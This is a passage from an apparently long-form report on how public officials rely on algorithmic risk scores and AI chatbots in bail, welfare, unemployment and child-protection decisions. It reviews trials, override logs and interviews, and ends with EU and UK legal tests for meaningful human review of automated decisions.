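3. They compare that estimate with the judge's actual record, and repeat the exercise for every judge.

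On this measure, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 percent figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

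The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator with only an override log could not have told the two groups apart. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

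These results rest on more assumptions than an override rate does. The line in the second step has to predict reasonably well what happens at 100 percent, and the judges have to be pursuing the goal the researchers measured. The second assumption is fairly safe in this city because the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Researchers have no such single outcome to measure for a caseworker who weighs need, fairness and the wording of a statute. The judges also mostly decided from a written report before the hearings, which generally lasted under five minutes. Officials who spend an hour with a family may have more information that the software lacks.

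### What the Polish log missed

In 2014, Poland introduced a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The software took 8 of its 24 answers from existing records. The counsellor supplied the other 16 after an interview, choosing from preset options that the unemployed person didn't see. People in the third profile, about a third of those profiled, lost access to most kinds of help. Counsellors could change the profile, and according to the ministry's figures from 2015, 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once.

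An override rate of 0.58 percent is compatible with half the counsellors having overridden the tool. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people. If each counsellor had profiled 234 people once each, 0.58 percent would be between one and two changes per counsellor. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not give the total number of cases, so the actual number of changes is unknown.

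The tool's accuracy is unlikely to explain why officials overrode it so rarely. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined its statistics in *Are the algorithms misleading?* and found unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and a formula fitted to prior assumptions instead of results. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which reports the government's decision to scrap the tool by December 2019.

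Counsellors could also influence the result through their choice of answers, which the log did not count as an override. One question, about what made it hard for the person to find work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the person's only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Counsellors also said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Other answers depended on a quick judgment, such as whether someone who would move abroad for good pay counted as willing to move abroad.

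If a counsellor chooses answers that lead to the profile she has in mind and then accepts it, the log records agreement even though the software has followed her judgement. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it without correcting it. How often they did so is unknown, so 0.58 percent is a poor guide to the counsellors' influence. The workarounds did not necessarily help the unemployed, since a counsellor could use them to put someone in the group that got almost nothing.

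A national average combines offices that used the system differently. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while elsewhere its result was one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person.

### What officials say about their own reliance

Researchers learned of workarounds like these by talking to staff. Snow also interviewed staff in children's services, with 13 interviews of about an hour each at four sites, one in the United States and three in Britain. The staff used, or were preparing to use, one of three tools. One tool raised flags by fixed rules, and the other two used machine learning.

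Nine of the 13 said they weighed the tool's output together with their own judgment and would sometimes change a decision because of it. Five said the tool had no effect on their decisions, or that they expected it to have none. Only one appeared to defer to the tool. The counts total more than 13 because some people fit two descriptions.

This is useful evidence against the idea that officials simply do what a computer tells them, but it can't show that deference is rare. Five of the 13 interviewees were not using their tool at the time. Two of them had an optional tool, and the other three were waiting for a delayed launch, so they were predicting their own behaviour. The tools' designers arranged the interviews, and staff at one site had been told not to base a decision solely on the tool. Staff in that position would know that admitting to deference could make them look unprofessional.

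Snow identified the one case of deference when an interviewee contradicted herself. The interviewee, who used the rule-based tool, said early on that even five flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a hypothetical child whom the tool had flagged five times, although the worker's own contact with the child had raised no concerns. The interviewee said she would investigate immediately. Snow included such scenarios in every interview, and without them this worker would have been classified as not deferring to the tool.

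Even that answer may not show deference, because looking into a possible danger to a child is the cautious thing to do. A worker closing a case against their own judgment because the score was low would be clearer evidence, but Snow found no example of this. One worker said they would never drop a case because of a low score. If that is typical, child protection staff may follow high scores much more readily than low ones, and a single figure for reliance would average the two.

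Officials cannot observe what they would have decided without the output, so they may sincerely report that a score made no difference when it drew their attention to one page of the file instead of another. Interviews are better at explaining why people use or ignore a tool. Several of Snow's interviewees distrusted their tool because they thought it couldn't take account of written case notes, although both machine learning tools did. Another had visited a school to discuss a child flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died. An override log would record that these workers disagreed with the software, but not that some of them were mistaken about how it worked.

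Snow also shows how ignoring whether staff follow a tool can distort its evaluation. She cites a 2019 impact study of the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect. According to Snow, the evaluators did not account for the 39 percent of practitioners who were not referring cases for further assessment when the tool required it. If many staff don't follow a tool, a comparison of outcomes before and after its launch measures the combined effect of the tool and the staff's resistance to it.

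### Why officials leave an output alone

Psychologists tend to explain over-reliance by the limits of human attention. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that the context in which officials work deserves as much study, and groups the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Several of these influences made it easier for counsellors to accept a result than to change it.

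In December 2014 the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Four minutes allows at most ten seconds for each of the 24 questions, or 15 if the counsellor asked only the 16 that the software couldn't fill in. Counsellors also had to type a justification if they changed the profile, but not if they accepted it.

Requiring officials to justify changes discourages arbitrary ones and gives auditors a record to read. But counsellors in Poland had to justify only their disagreements with the software. The software also displayed a warning that every change of profile was recorded, and the ministry could inspect those changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. A counsellor who accepted a bad classification ran less risk, because the computer had made it.

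An agency could make the effort of agreeing and disagreeing with the system more equal by asking officials for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed. This would take time in offices that have little to spare, but it would also show whether officials can explain the results they accept.

Targets had a less direct effect. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses, and this gave them a reason to help people who were likely to find work anyway. One manager described this as picking the raisins. Counsellors also saw people in the third profile less often, sometimes only twice a year, and one welcomed not having to "take care of them". These staff have little reason to move someone out of the third profile, even if the classification is doubtful. The 0.58 percent figure does not distinguish changes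 in a person's favour from changes against them, so it can't show whether this happened.

Judges in the US state of Kentucky received bail recommendations in some cases and not in others, which allowed Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, to compare their decisions. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that judges' decisions changed although the predictions of risk had not, so the judges were responding to more than new information. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the tool if a released defendant commits a crime. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't show what the judges were thinking.

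Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed. The tool was no more accurate in election season, so a higher agreement rate in those weeks reflects the judges' circumstances more than the tool's quality.

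Officials may also hold back because they can't override the system every time they disagree. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this as a limited budget of overrides. Suppose an official can override once in two days, and each day there is a 50 percent chance that an override would help someone, with an average gain of 10 when it does. Saving the override for the second day is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the official should use it on the first day only for a gain of at least 5. The official would therefore let through a first-day output they know is wrong if correcting it would gain the claimant only 4.

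If every gain in the example doubled, the value of waiting would double too, and the official would override just as often. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that the uncorrected errors are small. Real offices rarely set a fixed number of overrides, but a supervisor's limited patience or a shortage of places could have a similar effect.

The researchers compared the model with placements of homeless households in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, which caseworkers made on their own judgment, without a tool. The researchers reconstructed the usual pattern of placements from 34 facts about each household and counted departures from it as discretion. The odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern fell by 19 percent when more households than usual had left transitional housing, the scarcer and more supportive option, in the previous week. Departures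 of all kinds were more common on Mondays than on other weekdays and less common at weekends.

Some of these departures may be errors in the reconstructed pattern, and Monday's cases may differ from Thursday's. Still, the study suggests caution in comparing override rates before and after a new tool arrives, because officials' willingness to depart from the norm may change with the number of free beds, even if the tool has no effect on officials.

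### Where the evidence comes from

Research on officials' discretion covers a few services and countries far better than others. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* reviews 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025.

| Sector | Studies |
|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 |
| Employment services | 4 |
| General administration | 2 |
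| Policing | 1 |
| Courts | 1 |

Six of the studies were from Sweden, four from the Netherlands and two from the United Kingdom. Australia, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Poland, Portugal, the United States, China and Chile had one each. The reviewers conclude that automation limits discretion most in employment services and least in policing, but the policing finding is based on a single study.

The reviewers searched one database, Scopus, and kept only open-access social science articles in English. They also required phrases such as "algorithmic decision" together with "public sector" or a similar term. The abstract of the bail study by Angelova and colleagues contains none of these, so the search would probably have missed it. The review is better evidence of what scholars of public administration have studied than of everything known about officials and software. The reviewers also classified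 how each study describes the change in discretion, but did not measure reliance.

How well officials' reliance can be measured depends on what agencies record. The Polish system logged each change of profile with its justification, along with the length of interviews, and the ministry reported on the reasons for changes in 2014. The US city kept the risk report that the judge saw, the decision, and any later arrest or missed court date, and the researchers obtained all of these. Australia's DEWR could not give Deloitte a record of its officials' discretionary decisions because it had none. National registers help little, because agencies can answer their questions on human involvement, such as whether a system requires human review, without counting overrides.

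Even the Polish and American records, as the researchers describe them, do not show what the official would have decided without the software. To learn this, an agency could ask officials for a provisional decision before they see the software's output. It would need to do this in only a sample of cases, but it would have to keep the first answer when an official changed it.

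## What trials and experiments show about officials' reliance

In a randomised trial, chance determines in which cases officials see the software's output. With enough cases, those decided with the output and those decided without it will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how worried a caller sounded. A difference in decisions between the two groups can therefore measure officials' reliance on the output.

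Field trials are better evidence of whether a tool helps overall, because officials decide real cases and researchers can follow what happens to the people afterwards. Survey experiments use made-up cases and are less realistic, but they are better evidence of what people do when a tool is wrong, because researchers can plant a wrong output and see who follows it. For example, they could put the 400 for Nadia's claim on a participant's screen with the employer's letter in the file beside it, which no agency could reasonably do to a real claimant.

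### A risk score in Colorado child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a field trial in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers there discuss new reports of abuse or neglect and choose about 30 percent of the families to investigate. The trial randomly assigned families to a score group or a comparison group. After a team had heard the whole report, one member looked up the family in a scoring tool. If the family was in the score group, the tool showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. It showed no score for families in the comparison group.

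The score estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5 percent, 15 meant 14 percent and 20 meant 48 percent. The model used past records, not the new report, and workers could look up nearly all of those records themselves. Consulting the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could see it.

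The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The researchers assigned whole households, because a team makes one decision for all the children in a home. They tracked each household through the mother and kept it in the same group if someone reported it again. This happened often, and the average child appeared in 2.2 reports. In a similar trial elsewhere, researchers assigned teams and days instead, so a family reported twice had two chances of being scored, which made the comparison group less distinct. Assigning households also has a drawback, because siblings share a home and a decision and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated children would. Grimon and Mills widened their margins of error to allow for this.

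The trial measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after a child was enrolled. The table's last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with score | Probability if no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
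| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six outcomes fell, but none of the changes met the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05. The change in an index combining all six did meet it (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the way of combining them. Other ways gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. The trial is good evidence that the score did not make children less safe, and reasonable evidence that it made them safer. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

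The results for Black children come from a sample of only 170. Without the score, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children, after allowing for differences in risk score. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The researchers detected no offsetting rise in harm, but the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children, too few to rule one out. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged and other children narrowed by 50 to 80 percent, though this could be chance. An earlier version of the study reported the narrowing as highly significant because of a software error, which the researchers have since corrected.

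The teams were almost equally likely to investigate families at every score, with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not change. They had good reasons not to rely on the score alone. The new report often mattered more than the family's history, and state law required an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. A high score also meant that a child was likely to enter care, which did not show that a visit would help. Investigators had already visited 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

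The teams that saw the score nevertheless seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Among the children not investigated, those in the score group later had fewer hospital visits related to harm, although this result is only marginally significant. Both groups started out alike and no investigator visited these children, so the most likely explanation is that the teams with the score had chosen to investigate more of the children in danger. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the group without the score.

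The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, teams were more likely to mention who had custody, which other children were in the home, and what was new or urgent. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them pay more attention to the current report. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder. Still, for 11 percent of the children in the score group, workers tried the tool and found it temporarily unavailable, and those children fared much like the comparison group.

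Seeing the score changed whom these teams visited, but their reliance would be close to zero if measured only by how far their decisions moved towards the score.

### A risk score for judges

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, identifies a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real cases. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence. The scores are based on age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, and another formula turns them into a bail recommendation.

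In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. The judge could release the defendant on a signed promise to return, or demand cash bail. The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that providing the scores and recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

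In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
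| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge demanded cash bail about as often with the tool as without it, but from somewhat different people, because the tool made some decisions more lenient and others stricter. Seeing the recommendation led the judge to follow it in about 19 percent of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it.

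Random assignment also let the researchers test whether the new choices were better, even though they couldn't observe what defendants held on bail would have done if released. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, say 70, would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 52 of those 70 without the tool and 55 with it, the tool has spared three people needless bail. The difference would still be three if the unknown number were 80, because that number is the same in both groups.

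On this measure, the judge made about as many mistakes with the tool as without it. In the first year's data, the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group. Of these, 211 were rearrested in the group without the tool and 202 in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

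Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, at least in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. Angelova and colleagues found that a tool would have done better than most judges, but they held the release rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendations as they stood, and the tool recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it. Both findings can be true, because a tool can rank people well by risk and still have its threshold for recommending cash bail in the wrong place.

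*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The researchers assigned each defendant, rather than each case, to a group, so that a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Utah's judges were much stricter than the tool. They demanded cash bail against its advice in 52.7 percent of all cases without its recommendation and in 46.1 percent with it. The rate of agreement with the tool rose from about 42 to 48 percent, a gain similar to Wisconsin's. But in Utah the effect was mostly in one direction, and the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent. A tool's effect on the number of people facing bail therefore depends partly on how strict the local judges already were.

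The Wisconsin results are preliminary and cover a single judge. They weakly suggest that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the tool's development, also helped to fund both trials. That is a reason for caution, although a funder's influence is unlikely to explain a finding of no gain in accuracy.

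### Advice from a machine and advice from an expert

Three survey experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), tested the common worry that people trust computers more than they trust other people. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence they saw. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

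| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The researchers call this an absence of automation bias, but they tested something narrower than the term usually means. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert who gave the same advice, but they may still have followed both too readily. If 60 percent of people accept a wrong answer whether it comes from a computer or a colleague, the computer has no extra influence, but most of them still decide the claim wrongly.

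The second study also varied the ethnic background of the person in the case. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about that person's group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The effect was about as strong for human advice as for the algorithm's. Human oversight can therefore add discrimination to a system that had none, if reviewers question high risk scores for one group and accept them for another.

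Civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that they were on their guard because the survey came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help pick out people for scrutiny. That may be right, but the participants had also changed between the studies, so the difference may instead come from their being officials. Repeating the survey with officials some years later would help to separate the two explanations, because the effect may fade if the scandal caused it.

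The Colorado trial gives weak evidence against selective adherence, in which officials accept only the scores that confirm a stereotype. Social workers investigated Black children with low scores less, whereas selective adherence would have led them to ignore those scores. The numbers are too small to settle the matter.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They report that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever AI it came from.

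The 55 percent figure measures only how often overseers agreed with the system's advice, but it was the same for the fair and biased systems. Overseers who could detect discrimination should have rejected the biased advice more often. Changing the software did more good than human oversight, since the fair version reduced bias by gender, though not by nationality.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim for people who see individual cases and have no figures on how the AI treats each group. Discrimination is often invisible in a single case. If a system rejects 30 percent of women and 20 percent of equally qualified men, each rejection may look reasonable, and only someone who compares the rejection rates will notice. The participants worked in the private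 sector, and officials may have different training and duties. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from a University of Washington laboratory experiment on hiring.

### Generative AI for caseworkers

Language models give staff text instead of a score, and two recent trials tested what staff do with it. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits in California, based on mistakes that government staff commonly make. A comparison group of 31 worked without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions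 from 53 to 100 percent.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots averaged 57 percent and those with the most accurate 76 percent. The averages conceal a large difference between right and wrong suggestions. The next table covers the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy that a chatbot would need for its right suggestions to make up for its wrong ones:

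break-even accuracy = (score alone − score with wrong suggestion) ÷ (score with right suggestion − score with wrong suggestion)

| Questions | Alone | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

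On hard questions, caseworkers alone did no better than guessing, so even a poor chatbot would help them. On easy questions, three in four would have been right without help, but fewer than one in three were right when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. This is automation bias in the full sense, because many of the caseworkers who were misled would probably have known the answer.

The experiment was modelled on a chatbot built by a company called Nava. That chatbot scored 85 percent on the researchers' multiple-choice questions and 76 percent on a sample of them in open-ended form. Both scores are close to the break-even point for easy questions, which is 81 percent. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that a chatbot errs as often on easy questions as on hard ones, and because the 81 percent is based on only four easy questions. It still suggests that an agency should be more careful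 about offering a chatbot for routine questions than for unusual ones.

Caseworkers also ignored much good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Once the chatbot was about 80 percent accurate, making it more accurate did little to improve caseworkers' answers, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau." The same people followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones because they could not tell them apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Telling staff to trust the tool more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Quoting the relevant rule beside each suggestion might reduce both, if staff have time to read it. The researchers are now testing this.

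Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with officials who do decide claims. When a worker in Colorado leaves a job and claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator often has to send the worker or the employer further questions. The researchers trained a language model to draft these questions. Eight adjudicators then wrote questions for past claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others, in random order. Six members of the agency's quality team compared the 788 resulting drafts in pairs, without knowing which had involved AI.

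All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Time spent editing the drafts on complex claims cancelled out the time saved on simple ones. The adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8 without it. The quality team did not prefer the drafts written with the tool.

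Without a randomised comparison, Colorado might have concluded that the model was a success. The quality team preferred the model's own drafts to the questions the agency had actually sent, by 54 to 31 percent. But it also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the agency's, by 56 to 26 percent. These adjudicators may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial, and they had no backlog. A before-and-after study would have counted the effects of these differences as effects of the model.

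Magesh and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance. Adjudicators used only 22 percent of the drafts unchanged and discarded 1 percent, and the quality team preferred the edited drafts to the raw ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not plant errors or count how many the adjudicators caught. An adjudicator could improve the wording of a question and still not notice that the model left out the most important one. The trial also covered only the questions, so it can't show whether more claimants would have received the right decision.

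Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality team strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. The tool may help weaker or newer staff catch up, but evidence from two people is very weak. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, also reports larger gains for newer staff in Los Angeles. That report comes partly from Nava, which has an interest in the result.

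Other research tests only the model, not how workers use it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) used language models to track progress in a Canadian child welfare agency's case notes. The models missed developments that took a social worker's judgment to recognise, which is where staff most wanted help. Finding out whether staff would notice such gaps needs a separate trial.

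### Whether the results carry over to daily work

The effect of seeing an output ranged from small to very large. Judges' agreement rose by about six percentage points, while a correct suggestion tripled caseworkers' success on hard questions. How much people already knew may explain part of the difference. The judge in Wisconsin had a police affidavit and heard from lawyers, and the Colorado teams had a detailed report of what had happened to the child. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only a question and a few facts about an invented client, and only 4 percent called themselves very familiar with the material. But the trials also differed in task, tool and working conditions, so this explanation is a guess.

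| Trial | Who decided | Real consequences | Working conditions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado child protection | About 170 social workers | Yes | Normal team meetings | 17 months |
| Wisconsin bail | One judge | Yes | Normal hearings | 30 months, first 12 analysed |
| Colorado unemployment | Eight adjudicators | No, past claims | No backlog | Five weeks or more |
| Los Angeles benefits | 125 nonprofit caseworkers | No, test questions | Survey | 45 questions |

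Higher stakes could increase or reduce reliance. People may check an output more carefully when a child could be hurt, or follow it more closely because they fear blame for departing from it. Survey participants have neither reason. In Los Angeles, 37 percent failed a difficult test of whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers reasonably kept their answers because real caseworkers are distracted too, but boredom with a survey may affect reliance differently from the pressure of waiting cases.

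None of these trials randomly assigned officials to different workloads, which is a serious gap. The Colorado adjudicators could take their time editing a draft, whereas Nadia's caseworker had thirty claims to finish by the evening. Magesh and colleagues expect their tool to be most valuable during a surge in claims, when agencies hire inexperienced staff quickly. But staff would also have the least time and knowledge to catch the tool's mistakes during a surge.

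Training and teamwork may explain some of the good results in child protection. Managers had shown the social workers examples of cases that the score should not decide, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. The workers knew what information the score used, and they had to decide unanimously as a group. An agency that gave the same score to one untrained person working alone could not count on the same benefit.

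It is unclear how reliance changes over time. In the child protection trial, the effect was similar through the first three-quarters, though the estimates for each period are imprecise. After the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers tried a real chatbot at work for 14 weeks, and their use of it tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Officials who use a tool for years might learn its weaknesses or gradually stop checking it.

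What people learn during a trial can also distort its result. A judge who sees the scores in half the cases may start to estimate them in the other half, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Wisconsin data to examine how judges' behaviour during an experiment can shift the estimated effect. Assigning each office to a single condition would reduce the problem, but few agencies have enough offices to do this.

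The agencies in these trials are unlikely to be typical. Colorado's labour department took part because it had a secure computer system for the data and managers willing to spare staff for the research, and it chose the adjudicators partly for their interest and availability. The child protection office was willing to hide a score from its staff for more than a year and let outsiders link its files to hospital records. An agency with a badly designed system, poor records or a large backlog is less able to run such a trial and has more reason to avoid one.

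All the field trials tested risk scores, and the trials with caseworkers tested language models. None tested a payment calculator like the one that produced Nadia's 400, although such simple calculations make up most automation in some governments. An official might trust a calculated amount more than a prediction, because arithmetic looks certain. An agency could test this safely by mixing past claims, some with planted errors, into a normal day's queue.

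## When human review is meaningful

In several countries, whether the law treats a decision as automated depends on an official's involvement. Nadia's protection may therefore depend on whether the caseworker who accepted the 400 counts as having taken part in the decision. In the trials, people often looked at a wrong output and approved it anyway, so it matters what the law requires of the official reviewing it.

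### The legal tests in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover explicit consent, some contracts, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable protections. European regulators' joint guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid the article with a "token gesture" of human oversight. It is less clear how much oversight is enough. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, says that nobody has fully defined the term and cites researchers who found few court rulings to go on.

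The most important ruling so far concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who couldn't get a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score didn't count as a decision, neither company would owe her an explanation, since the lender doesn't know how the score works and the agency wouldn't be the one deciding.

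The case was about private lending, and the Court did not define "strongly". But many governments divide the work the same way, with one office calculating a fraud score and another acting on it. If the second office stopped payments to nearly everyone who scored above 70, a court could reasonably treat the score as the decision, even if an official signed each letter.

Dutch agencies have more specific advice on such scores. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) considers that an agency may select people for checks automatically, without a special law, if it has dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. In August 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the Dutch tax authority for a plan to meet these conditions. One of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority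 could not show that it did. An agency needs records to show a regulator whether such intervention took place.

Britain had the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An agency may make most significant decisions this way if it tells people about the decisions, lets them respond and contest the result, and arranges human intervention for those who want it. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records, so a disability benefits office would need the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

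The intelligence services have a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so having an officer who could reject decisions but never does would be enough to avoid that label. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of human involvement meaningful or not.

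The Act does not define "meaningful" beyond an instruction to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, proposed a fuller test in March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must:

- assess the decision while there is still time to affect it,
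- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks,
- take account of the relevant data.

In its draft guidance, the ICO wants meaningful human review of every decision, so spot checks are not enough. It doesn't count the people who designed the system or entered the data as reviewers, and it advises organisations to record what the reviewer did. The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, describes guidance on the subject as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions under regulations that took effect on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*.

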